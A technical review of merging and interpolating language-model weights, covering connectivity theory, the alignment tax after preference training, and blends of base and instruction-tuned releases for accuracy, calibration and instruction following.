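Matching weights by similarity alone did almost nothing, and left the Pythia-1B barrier at 4.75. With the full method, the midpoint of the Pythia-6.9B pair went from a perplexity of 558 to 15.7, against about 13 for the originals. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between, so lower is better.)

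I would not read these barriers as evidence that the merged models are nearly intact.

Li and Shen trained the adjustments on WikiText's training articles. A tenth of the way along the Pythia-6.9B line, perplexity falls to 9.7, well below that of either original model, so the low barrier probably comes partly from adaptation to that kind of text. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, an original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the plain average 35.5% and the aligned average 64.4%.

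A model and its fine-tuned version don't need their hidden units reordered to match, because fine-tuning starts with the units already in the same order. That removes one obstacle, but it doesn't explain why the models between the two work well.

### Nearly linear outputs

The simplest explanation is that alignment training changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly. Let f(θ) be the scores a network gives to possible answers for some input, and let τ be the task vector. A Taylor expansion along the line gives

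f(θ₀ + α·τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α·g + ½·α²·h

where g is the slope of the output in the direction of τ and h is its curvature. If h is negligible, setting α = 1 shows that g is about f(θ₁) − f(θ₀). Substituting that back gives

f(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α)·f(θ₀) + α·f(θ₁)

so averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the outputs.

If we keep the curvature term, the weight average differs from the output average by −½·α(1 − α)·h. The two-weight network from earlier, which multiplies its weights together, has τ = (0.4, −1.0) and h = 2 × 0.4 × (−1.0) = −0.8. At α = 0.25 the formula gives 0.075, which is exactly the difference between averaging weights (1.925) and averaging outputs (1.85). Because h is quadratic in τ, halving the weight change would cut the difference to a quarter.

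Linear outputs would also rule out a barrier in the loss. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. This loss is a convex function of the scores, so the loss at an average of two sets of scores can't exceed the average of the two losses, which is the chord. Accuracy has no such guarantee because it isn't convex.

*Model soups* (2022) fits this account. It averages the weights of many fine-tuned versions of one model, and the result can perform nearly as well as an ensemble that runs every version and combines their outputs. But the account only explains why averaging weights would work about as well as averaging outputs, not why an average would beat both models. It also can't be exactly right for CLIP, where Morelli and colleagues found that averaging weights restored the original representations better than averaging the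 representations themselves. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still describes it as unclear why averaged weights work so well as an ensemble.

### Diverse features

Lin and colleagues suggest why the average can beat both models. In their simplified setting, a model picks n weak features of the input and passes them to a linear classifier. With probability p, a feature fails for a given class and points to a random one instead. Model a handles one task and model b another, and they share n_o features.

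Their measure of success, ξ, is the average model's gain in accuracy over each specialist on its own task, averaged over the two tasks. They write ξ⁽¹⁾ for the gain when the tasks have the same classes and ξ⁽²⁾ for the gain when the tasks have no classes in common. Proposition 5.1 states that

ξ⁽¹⁾ − ξ⁽²⁾ = F_p( √2·(1 − p)·n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p)·√n ) ≥ 0

F_p gives the accuracy, which is the probability that the correct class scores higher than every other class. It increases with its argument, the strength of the evidence. The second term is the accuracy of one model alone. Since ξ⁽²⁾ is zero, the whole expression is the gain from averaging two models of similar tasks.

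For n = 16, these are the arguments of F_p, each to be multiplied by (1 − p):

| Shared features (n_o) | One model | Average, by the proposition | Average, with both parts averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.62 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If two models each use 16 features and have none in common, the averaged model uses 32, and these rarely all fail together. The second model adds nothing if it uses the same 16 features as the first.

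The last column addresses a problem with the middle row. The proposition's formula gives each shared feature twice the influence of an unshared one, as output averaging would. But Lin and colleagues define their average model as the product of an averaged feature selector and an averaged classifier, which gives a shared feature four times the influence. The same calculation with that ratio gives (16 + 4 × 8) / √(16 + 16 × 8) = 48/12 = 4.00, so the gain disappears at half overlap. The idea that diverse features help still holds after this correction, but the gain is more fragile than the proposition suggests.

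The assumptions also describe a much simpler system than a language model. The assumed model has one layer of features and performs classification, its features fail independently and at the same rate, and other noise is small. Lin and colleagues applied the result to a 26-layer transformer by analogy, treating ordinary language tasks as one task and alignment as the other. They argue that the two tasks are more similar in the lower layers, so averaging should help most there. They found that averaging only those layers improved both reward and language-task scores.

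That fits the proposition but doesn't clearly follow from it. Lower layers probably also share more of their features, and more overlap reduces the gain. Lin and colleagues didn't measure the overlap, so there is no way to tell which effect should be larger.

The theory explains barriers even less well. It predicts that averaging models of unrelated tasks does no harm, but averages of PaliGemma and a robot policy trained from it failed every robot task at middle ratios. The theory uses a single-layer model, which cannot represent the interactions between layers that cause such failures. At best, diverse features explain why averaged models can outperform both original models when the line between them is already good.

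### Flat regions

Hu and colleagues explain their calibration results geometrically. They suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model into a sharp minimum, where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly and the model is overconfident. In their account, the base model sits in a flatter region, and interpolation moves the weights back towards it. Other researchers have linked flat regions to better calibration and better performance on new data.

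Another explanation compares merging to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible sets of weights instead of trusting one. On this view, the base model is like a prior belief, and a merging ratio below 1 stops the instruction data from overriding it completely. An older argument of this type supports averaging the weights a network passes through during training by treating them as samples scattered around one good solution. That argument doesn't carry over directly to a base model and its instruction-tuned release, because they are just two points from different stages of training.

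Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why some merged models are more accurate than both originals. They also didn't measure flatness, which they could have done by adding equal amounts of random noise to the base, merged and instruction-tuned models and checking which model's loss rises fastest. They cite Frankle and colleagues for the claim that a fine-tuned model stays connected to its starting point, but that experiment compared two copies with each other, not a trained model with the model it started from.

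Extending the line further past the instruction-tuned model (α = 1) lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 75.4% at α = 1.1 to 10.3% at α = 2. This doesn't settle the matter, because a sharp minimum would explain the drop, but so would the curvature term in the Taylor expansion, which makes the departure from linear outputs eight times as large at α = 2 as at α = 0.5.

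### Why shared ancestry is not a guarantee

Some papers treat connectivity as settled whenever two models come from the same base. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, average an instruct model, which answers directly, with a thinking model, which reasons at length first. Their Proposition 1 states that for any two such models from one base, and any α,

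L(θ(α)) ≤ max{ L(θ₀), L(θ₁) } + ε

where L is the loss and ε is a small tolerance. The proof starts from a "theorem" that fine-tuned models stay in the basin of their pretrained model, and concludes that the line between them stays there too.

Neyshabur and colleagues observed the theorem's result in image classifiers but did not prove it for networks in general. The proof also assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. If the basin is only a connected region of low loss, a straight line between two models in it can leave the region and come back.

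The general claim also has counterexamples. The copies that Frankle and colleagues split at k = 0 had identical starting weights but still ended up with a large barrier between them. Pretraining makes such a barrier less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can land in a small number of separate basins, which correspond to different ways of generalising to unfamiliar text. A search found no reordering of the hidden units that would join the basins.

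Yang and colleagues also point out that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. At a similarity of 0.99, two weight vectors of equal length are still separated by 14% of that length. More importantly, cosine similarity gives no information about the loss along the line between the models.

Even where the proposition holds, it guarantees little, because it allows an average to be as bad as the worse model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one of the paper's pairs of models scored 20.0% and 43.3%, and their equal average scored 20.0%. This satisfies the inequality if L is the error rate, but it is about 12 points below the mean of the two models' scores. The test has only 30 problems, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

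A guarantee would require limits on both curvature and distance. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to distance along the line is never below −κ, the loss can rise above the chord by at most κ·‖τ‖²/8, where ‖τ‖ is the distance between the models. Shared ancestry helps keep ‖τ‖ small, but it doesn't limit κ, and long or aggressive training can still make ‖τ‖ large. Nobody has a practical way to bound κ for a large language model, so the dependable check is to evaluate several models along the line.

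## Averaging the models before and after preference training

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the alignment tax by averaging the weights of a small preference-trained language model with those of the SFT model it started from. The averaged model kept older skills better than almost every other remedy they tried. A year later, researchers at Alibaba found that the same kind of averaging made one of their models worse than ordinary preference training alone. Both studies used models that are now old, but newer experiments suggest the results may differ because averaging helps when preference training has done real damage, and otherwise mostly undoes the improvement from that training.

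### The OpenLLaMA-3B experiment

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama model, partly because its pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting SFT model corresponds to α = 0 in their averages.

They then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the current model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model picked the best response to each prompt. Fine-tuning on those 2,048 responses produced the model for the next round. The final model corresponds to α = 1.

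The plots show average reward on one axis and a skill the model had before preference training on the other. Reading comprehension is measured by F1 score on DROP and SQuAD, commonsense by accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and translation by how much the model's English translation of a French text overlaps with a human's.

As reward rose during training, reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while commonsense improved at first and then fell. A developer who tracked only commonsense would have seen no alignment tax early in the run.

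### Averaging against other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with most of the standard ways to limit forgetting:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps a model from partway through training | After 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds |
| L1 and L2 penalties | Penalise distance from the SFT weights | Five strengths of each |
| LoRA | Trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
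| Distillation | Penalises changes in the model's outputs | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Lowers the reward as output probabilities move away from the SFT model's | Three strengths |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into preference training | 0.25 to 4 times the preference data |

Lin and colleagues also tried a moving average of the weights during training. Every method reduced the tax but gave up some reward. Averaging the weights after training had a better Pareto front than nearly all the other methods. They report this comparison as plotted curves without a table of scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the advantage.

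The comparison may favour averaging for two reasons. First, testing another value of α requires only an evaluation, whereas testing another penalty strength requires a new training run, so it is easier to search the averaging curve thoroughly. Second, the penalised models were trained differently. Lin and colleagues collected the best responses from an unpenalised run of ten rounds and fine-tuned the SFT model on them with the penalty added. Applying the penalty in every round might have given better or worse results.

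Lin and colleagues had to test the KL penalty in a separate experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced forgetting, but averaging gave a better trade-off. They could not test much weaker penalties because, in more than 20 runs, the model collapsed below 0.05 before it reached its highest reward.

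Replay was the strongest competitor to averaging. It did better on reading comprehension, while averaging did better on commonsense and translation. The reading comprehension result fits the improvement on DROP that Ouyang and colleagues got from replay with InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues attribute replay's weaker results to how little of the pretraining data it covered. Their preference data came to about 400 million tokens, and the largest replay set was four times that size, or 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion. That is about 0.13%, although the paper gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. Low coverage is only a partial explanation, since a random sample contains roughly the same mix of text as the whole.

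Lin and colleagues repeated the averaging test on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model that other researchers had trained with DPO, and again found a strong Pareto front. They scored the replies with a publicly available preference model this time, which is reassuring because they had used their own reward model in the main experiment. Using separate ratios for different groups of layers improved the curves further. For a single ratio, they recommend α = 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training.

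### A less favourable result from Qwen's team

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), Lu, Yu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team tested averaging on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4, then averaged its weights with those from before DPO. The starting point was an SFT model for each Qwen model and Meta's released assistant for Llama.

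They measured capability with 12 benchmarks in seven categories, including mathematics, coding and knowledge. For alignment, they used two tests with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench gives replies a score out of 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often the judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply, after a correction for length. Each cell gives the score before DPO, after DPO and after merging:

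| Model | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 / 41.8 / 42.0 | 4.37 / 4.59 / 4.56 | 3.99 / 4.79 / 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 / 58.4 / 58.2 | 6.97 / 7.18 / 6.90 | 10.71 / 11.66 / 10.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 / 58.0 / 56.8 | 7.97 / 8.04 / 8.15 | 22.92 / 24.10 / 24.12 |

On Qwen1.5-7B, merging lowered the benchmark average by 0.2, MT-Bench by 0.28 and AlpacaEval by 1.65 compared with the DPO model. The merged model also scored below the SFT model on both preference tests.

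That last comparison is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues estimate that inconsistent judging gives MT-Bench scores a standard deviation of about 0.05 and AlpacaEval scores one of about 0.5. The difference between two scores is noisier, with standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.7. The merged model scores below the SFT model by almost exactly one of these standard deviations on both tests. It scores below the DPO model by about four on MT-Bench and a little over two on AlpacaEval, so that loss is probably real.

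Merging also had very little to recover. DPO had raised the 7B model's benchmark average by 1.1 points and improved five of the seven categories. Coding fell from 23.0 to 22.1, and a test of whether replies stay in the right language fell from 75.0 to 71.7. Merging raised coding to 24.0, above both original models, but raised the language score only to 72.5. The language test has 244 prompts, so DPO lowered the score by about eight prompts and merging recovered two.

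Merging lowered scores more in the categories that DPO had improved. DPO had raised instruction following from 34.3 to 38.0, and merging lowered it to 35.7. Reading comprehension had risen from 69.2 to 71.9 with DPO and fell to 69.8 after merging.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a one-time merge reduces the tax at the expense of preference scores, but in their Llama results, merging lowered the benchmark average and left the preference scores the same or slightly better. More than half of the drop in the average comes from the language test, where the merged model failed on 11 more of the 244 prompts than the DPO model did. A different set of prompts could easily have given a different result.

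Averaging also no longer outperformed the other remedies. On Qwen1.5-7B, a moving average during training matched merging on the benchmark average and scored higher on AlpacaEval (12.92 versus 10.01). LoRA and an adjusted KL penalty did better than merging on both measures. Lu and colleagues tried five merge weights between 0.1 and 0.9 but report only one merge per model, so it is hard to tell how the other weights compare. Their own method merges repeatedly during training instead of once at the end.

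### What could explain the difference

Neither the preference data nor the training algorithm can be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues used the Zephyr developers' version of UltraFeedback and the same algorithm, DPO, yet Lin and colleagues got a good curve from Zephyr. The starting models and the tests differed, though.

For example, the two studies measured reading comprehension differently. Both used DROP, but Lin and colleagues scored it by F1, which penalises extra words, while Lu and colleagues counted how many of the correct answer's keywords appeared in the reply. A model that has learned to put the right answer inside two polite sentences loses points only in the first study. Some of the loss that Lin and colleagues measured, and that averaging recovered, may therefore reflect the style of the answers.

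The strength of training probably matters too. DPO's β setting works like a KL penalty, keeping the model near its starting point. Lu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main runs, whereas the ten rounds of rejection sampling on OpenLLaMA-3B had no such constraint. When Lu and colleagues lowered β to 0.001, ordinary DPO reduced Qwen1.5-7B's MT-Bench score to 6.25, well below the SFT model's. They don't report a one-time merge of that model, although averaging would have had the most to recover there.

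### Newer tests of the same idea

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) comes close to filling that gap. It uses SFT, DPO or both in sequence to train two released assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests. It then averages each result with the assistant it started from, which gives six merges with very different amounts of damage to recover.

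The table uses two of the ten tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and StrongReject measures how well it resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful help. Each score cell again lists the scores for the model before preference training, the model after it, and the merged model, in that order. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Training | IFEval | StrongReject | IFEval loss recovered | Safety gain kept |
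|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 67.3 / 57.1 / 64.0 | 56.6 / 97.3 / 77.3 | 67% | 51% |
| Llama, DPO | 67.3 / 41.2 / 63.4 | 56.6 / 97.7 / 73.2 | 85% | 40% |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 67.3 / 43.3 / 62.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 83.3 | 78% | 62% |
| Qwen, SFT | 64.3 / 57.3 / 61.7 | 44.8 / 90.5 / 66.7 | 63% | 48% |
| Qwen, DPO | 64.3 / 63.2 / 62.5 | 44.8 / 63.6 / 50.1 | None | 28% |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 64.3 / 51.9 / 60.4 | 44.8 / 95.5 / 73.4 | 69% | 56% |

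On the chord baseline, the two percentages would add up to 100. In five of the six cases they add up to between 111 and 140, so averaging beat that baseline. The exception is Qwen after DPO, the only case with almost nothing to recover, since training had lowered IFEval by only 1.1 points. Averaging recovered none of that loss and gave up 72% of the safety gain, much like what Lu and colleagues found on Qwen1.5-7B.

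Even in the good cases, merging loses much of the safety improvement from training. The first Llama merge lost half of it. The paper reports only one merge per model and doesn't state the mixing ratio, so giving more weight to the safety-trained model might suit a developer better.

Replay here meant mixing in as many general examples as safety examples. Averaging beat replay on both tests in three of the six cases, and replay never beat averaging on both. LoRA kept nearly all of the safety gain in most cases, but in five of six it lowered IFEval further than full fine-tuning did. For Llama after SFT and DPO, the LoRA model's IFEval score was just 16.8. The researchers used a single learning rate for LoRA, a hundred times the one they give for full training, so LoRA might do much better with tuning.

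Their own method beat averaging on both tests in four of the six cases. During training, it calculates which weight changes would affect the loss on 400 general examples and removes those changes from each safety update. For Qwen after SFT and DPO, the resulting model scored 64.0 on IFEval and 97.1 on StrongReject, compared with 60.4 and 73.4 for the averaged model. The method lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. It cannot be used by someone who has only the two finished models, but a developer who can still change the training run should probably consider something like it before averaging.

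### After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much current post-training rewards correct answers rather than replies that people like. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If this training causes less forgetting than preference training, there is less lost capability for averaging to recover.

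Some recent evidence supports this. *Typhoon-S* (2026) reports that GRPO on a single narrow benchmark caused no broad loss of general ability and sometimes improved it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares two ways of training a model. Imitating a stronger model's answers lowered its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 87.6 to 83.6. Reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier model raised the score from 87.6 to 89.6. Averaging with the earlier model might help after the imitation, but after the reinforcement learning there is no loss on MATH500 to recover.

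*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) treats the loss of abilities such as instruction following and visual perception as a problem to manage during GRPO training.

Interpolation does seem to work between models trained this way. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) averaged two code-writing models whose reinforcement learning had used checkers of different strictness. As the weighting moved from one model to the other, the share of problems solved stayed nearly constant, while the failures shifted gradually from programs that exceeded resource limits to programs that gave wrong answers. Averaging reproduced a trade-off that would otherwise have required a series of training runs. However, both models had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether averaging can adjust behaviour, not whether it can recover lost skills.

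### After heavier retraining

The survey *Model Merging* describes averaging with an earlier model as common practice but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. One of the broader tests comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They define forgetting question by question:

F = (questions right before training and wrong after) / (all questions)

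Suppose training breaks 10 answers out of 100 and fixes 12 others. Accuracy rises by two points, but F is 10%. An unchanged benchmark average, like the one for Qwen1.5-1.8B after DPO, therefore doesn't rule out a lot of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues also subtract from F the amount that lucky guesses would produce. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, their formula attributes 2 points of F to luck.

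They concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three 7-billion-parameter models, each with the earlier model it was trained from. None of the three had just been through preference training. OpenThinker-7B, which learned from worked reasoning, improved slightly. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further pretrained on code, got worse with even a small share of the earlier model. Merged versions of OpenThinker3-7B, another reasoning model, often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer.

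Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models' weights had moved further apart than is usual in merging research. That would fit the curvature argument, in which the gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs grows with the square of the distance between the weights. They did not report measuring the distances, so this remains a guess.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports similar trouble from heavy specialisation. Goedel Prover, a model trained to write proofs for the proof checker Lean, had almost completely lost the ability to call external tools. SLERP merges at a range of ratios never produced a model that was strong at both proving and tool use. Training on examples of tool use in Lean, however, restored tool use in general.

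The best recent result for averaging also comes from heavy retraining, but with a further stage of training afterwards. *Thomson* (2026) continued pretraining a post-trained model on material from a target domain, averaged the result with the original model, and then ran post-training again. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training all protected general ability, but each weakened what the model learned about the domain by a similar amount. After the final post-training, none of the models trained in these ways beat one that had skipped the extra pretraining, on either general or domain tests.

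The averaged model beat it on both, as long as the extra pretraining was strong enough. This supports Lin and colleagues' finding that training fully and averaging afterwards works better than holding the training back. The last round of post-training may also have repaired damage from the merge itself, and the merged models that Harmon and colleagues tested had no such round.

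## Blending base and instruction-tuned releases: accuracy, calibration and instruction following

The preference-training studies averaged a model with a checkpoint from just before one stage of its training. Few people outside the company that trained the model have that checkpoint, but many developers release both the base model and the assistant, and anyone can average those. Hu and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in an October 2025 study, revised and published in July 2026. Many of their blends answered exam questions more accurately than either original and were less overconfident than the assistant. But most of these blends followed instructions much worse than the assistant.

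### Calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On a multiple-choice question, confidence usually means the probability the model gives to the option it picks. To measure calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

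Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is about 90%, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is about 50%, and 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and assigns 40% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

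### Confidence after instruction tuning

On MMLU-Pro, instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its ECE from 0.02 to 0.53. Tuning raised ECE in all eight models that Hu and colleagues tested, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The worst case was Gemma-3-1B, which after tuning had an ECE of 0.66 and got 14% of these mostly ten-option questions right, barely better than guessing.

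Nearly all of this change comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 33.6%. Merging mostly reverses this rise in confidence. At α = 0.5, the 12B model answers 35.2% of GPQA correctly with an ECE of 0.272, which implies an average confidence of about 62% if it is overconfident throughout.

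### The Gemma-3-12B blends

These are the results for Gemma-3-12B with SLERP. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a set drawn from high-school competitions.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | MATH level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 |
| 0.5 | 44.07 | 0.265 | 47.50 | 42.98 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 |

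Averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models equally produces a model that is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either one and removes about half of the calibration error added by instruction tuning. However, the averaged model scores 30 points lower than the instruction-tuned model on IFEval and 13 points lower on MATH.

Hu and colleagues call the curve of blends "Pareto-superior", but whether it is depends on the metrics compared. The halfway blend beats the assistant on both MMLU-Pro accuracy and ECE. It doesn't beat the base model on both, because the base model's ECE is far lower. If IFEval is included, the blend no longer beats the assistant on every metric.

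Some blends do worse than the chord baseline. At α = 0.6, the blended model scores 48.2 on IFEval and has an ECE of 0.31 on MMLU-Pro. Sending each query at random to either the base model or the assistant would give the same IFEval score with an ECE of at most 0.28.

For someone who wants an assistant, α = 0.9 looks like the better choice. It loses less than a point on both IFEval and MATH, gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, and removes a fifth of the added calibration error.

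Blending doesn't always raise accuracy on reasoning tests. On BBH, a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks, the 12B assistant scored 63.3%, higher than any of its blends.

### Other models and a jump at the last step

The mild cost at α = 0.9 doesn't carry over to Qwen or Llama. Each cell gives the score for the base model, the SLERP blend at α = 0.9 and the assistant:

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH level 5 |
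|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 / 28.5 / 29.8 | 0.02 / 0.53 / 0.64 | 20.9 / 60.8 / 70.4 | 7.3 / 37.2 / 38.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 / 49.8 / 47.8 | 0.04 / 0.34 / 0.48 | 20.3 / 77.6 / 80.6 | 24.9 / 63.1 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 / 29.1 / 28.1 | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.33 | 22.7 / 26.6 / 41.2 | 8.9 / 10.3 / 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 / 37.8 / 32.8 | 0.04 / 0.27 / 0.47 | 20.9 / 48.2 / 58.0 | 15.9 / 25.3 / 37.5 |
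| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 / 45.0 / 43.1 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.45 | 29.4 / 56.8 / 71.4 | 22.6 / 35.8 / 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 / 37.7 / 37.7 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.19 | 7.8 / 39.2 / 73.0 | 5.9 / 15.3 / 19.9 |

Moving Llama's weights a tenth of the way back to its base model removes nearly all of the added calibration error without lowering its MMLU-Pro score, but its IFEval score drops by 34 points. Qwen2.5-7B loses about 15 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH.

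These drops are suspiciously sudden. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-3B blends climbs steadily to 37.8% at α = 0.9, then falls by five points at α = 1. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE rises by 0.035 from α = 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1, and by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. The toxicity scores also jump between α = 0.9 and 1.

A difference in prompting could produce this pattern, for example if the researchers wrapped questions in chat markers for the released assistants but not for the blends. This is a guess, as Hu and colleagues don't discuss the jump. If it is right, some of the recovered calibration and lost instruction following comes from the prompt rather than the weights. Testing α = 0.99 and α = 1 with identical prompts would settle it, since the two models should score almost the same.

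### Model size and merging method

Hu and colleagues report that merging works better in larger models. The best Gemma blend beats the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by about one point at 4B and by more than four at 12B and 27B. The larger models also have smoother curves, so the exact blending ratio matters less.

The four-point gains shrink to 1.9 points at 12B and 2.5 at 27B when the blends are compared with the base models, which were already more accurate than the assistants at those sizes. The Qwen results don't show a steady trend with size either. The best blend gained 1.3 points over the assistant at 1.5B, 5.1 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B.

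They also suggest that the best ratio settles around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models. That holds for the two largest Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, but their best SLERP ratios on GPQA are 0.2 and 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B's best ratio on MMLU-Pro is 0.7.

The merging method mattered much less. Besides SLERP and ordinary averaging, the experiments also covered DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the weight changes (a tenth here) and removes conflicts between the rest. At α = 0.5, the three merged versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.1, 44.0 and 43.3 on MMLU-Pro, and their IFEval scores were within two points of each other.

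IFEval for Qwen2.5-7B is an exception. At α = 0.6, SLERP and ordinary averaging gave nearly the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro (45.5 and 45.6) and on MATH (30.0 and 30.5), but scored 53.4 and 32.7 on IFEval. It's hard to see how two such similar models could differ by 20 points on one test, so this may be another sign of inconsistent evaluation.

### Temperature scaling

There is a simpler way to make a model less confident. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

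p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two options have scores of 3 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 95% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 3. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

Hu and colleagues prefer merging to temperature scaling because temperature scaling can't raise accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and can't improve open-ended writing. They give no calibration measurements for temperature scaling, but other studies show it can work well. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The best temperature, 3.3, left an ECE of 0.09.

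In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared temperature scaling with another use of the base model. Their method keeps the assistant's answer and measures confidence as the average probability the base model gives to the words of that answer. These are the ECEs for the unmodified assistant, temperature scaling and BaseCal. MMLU is the older, easier version of MMLU-Pro, and TriviaQA asks factual questions without listing options.

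| Assistant | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 / 0.031 / 0.038 | 0.173 / 0.023 / 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.257 / 0.226 / 0.039 | 0.341 / 0.090 / 0.112 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.247 / 0.171 / 0.047 | 0.212 / 0.029 / 0.027 |

BaseCal needs no labelled answers, and the assistant still writes every reply, so it keeps all of its instruction following. It does require a second model in memory and an extra pass over each answer. Tan and colleagues also tested a form of temperature scaling that sets T without labels, by matching the base model's probabilities. It works only on multiple-choice questions, but it brought ECE on MMLU down to between 0.05 and 0.07, which weakens the objection that temperature scaling needs labels.

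In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared merging with temperature scaling. They trained six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on the models' own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then averaged each trained model's weights with its starting weights. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct. Temperature scaling gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the reported merge in all six cases. For Qwen-3-4B, training had raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. Merging lowered it to 0.240, temperature scaling to 0.154, and both together to 0.168.

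In that experiment, there was usually little calibration for merging to recover. Training changed the ECE of the three Llama models by less than 0.01. It clearly damaged Qwen-3-4B's calibration, but the blends of that model mostly gained calibration but lost accuracy, and none was more accurate than the trained version. Yeom and colleagues used merging to undo a short round of self-training, a much smaller change than full instruction tuning, so their results don't refute the Gemma ones. Still, merging seems like the wrong method for someone who only wants better-calibrated confidence scores.

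### Diversity

Instruction tuning can also make a model give nearly the same reply every time. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on prompts that have many good answers and found much less variety than among human writers. The benchmark takes ten replies to each prompt, groups equivalent answers and counts the groups (*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, 2025). A separate utility score rewards the quality of each reply but gives no credit for repeats. Hu and colleagues ran the benchmark on the Gemma-3-12B blends and plotted a curve that includes models with both high utility and high variety.

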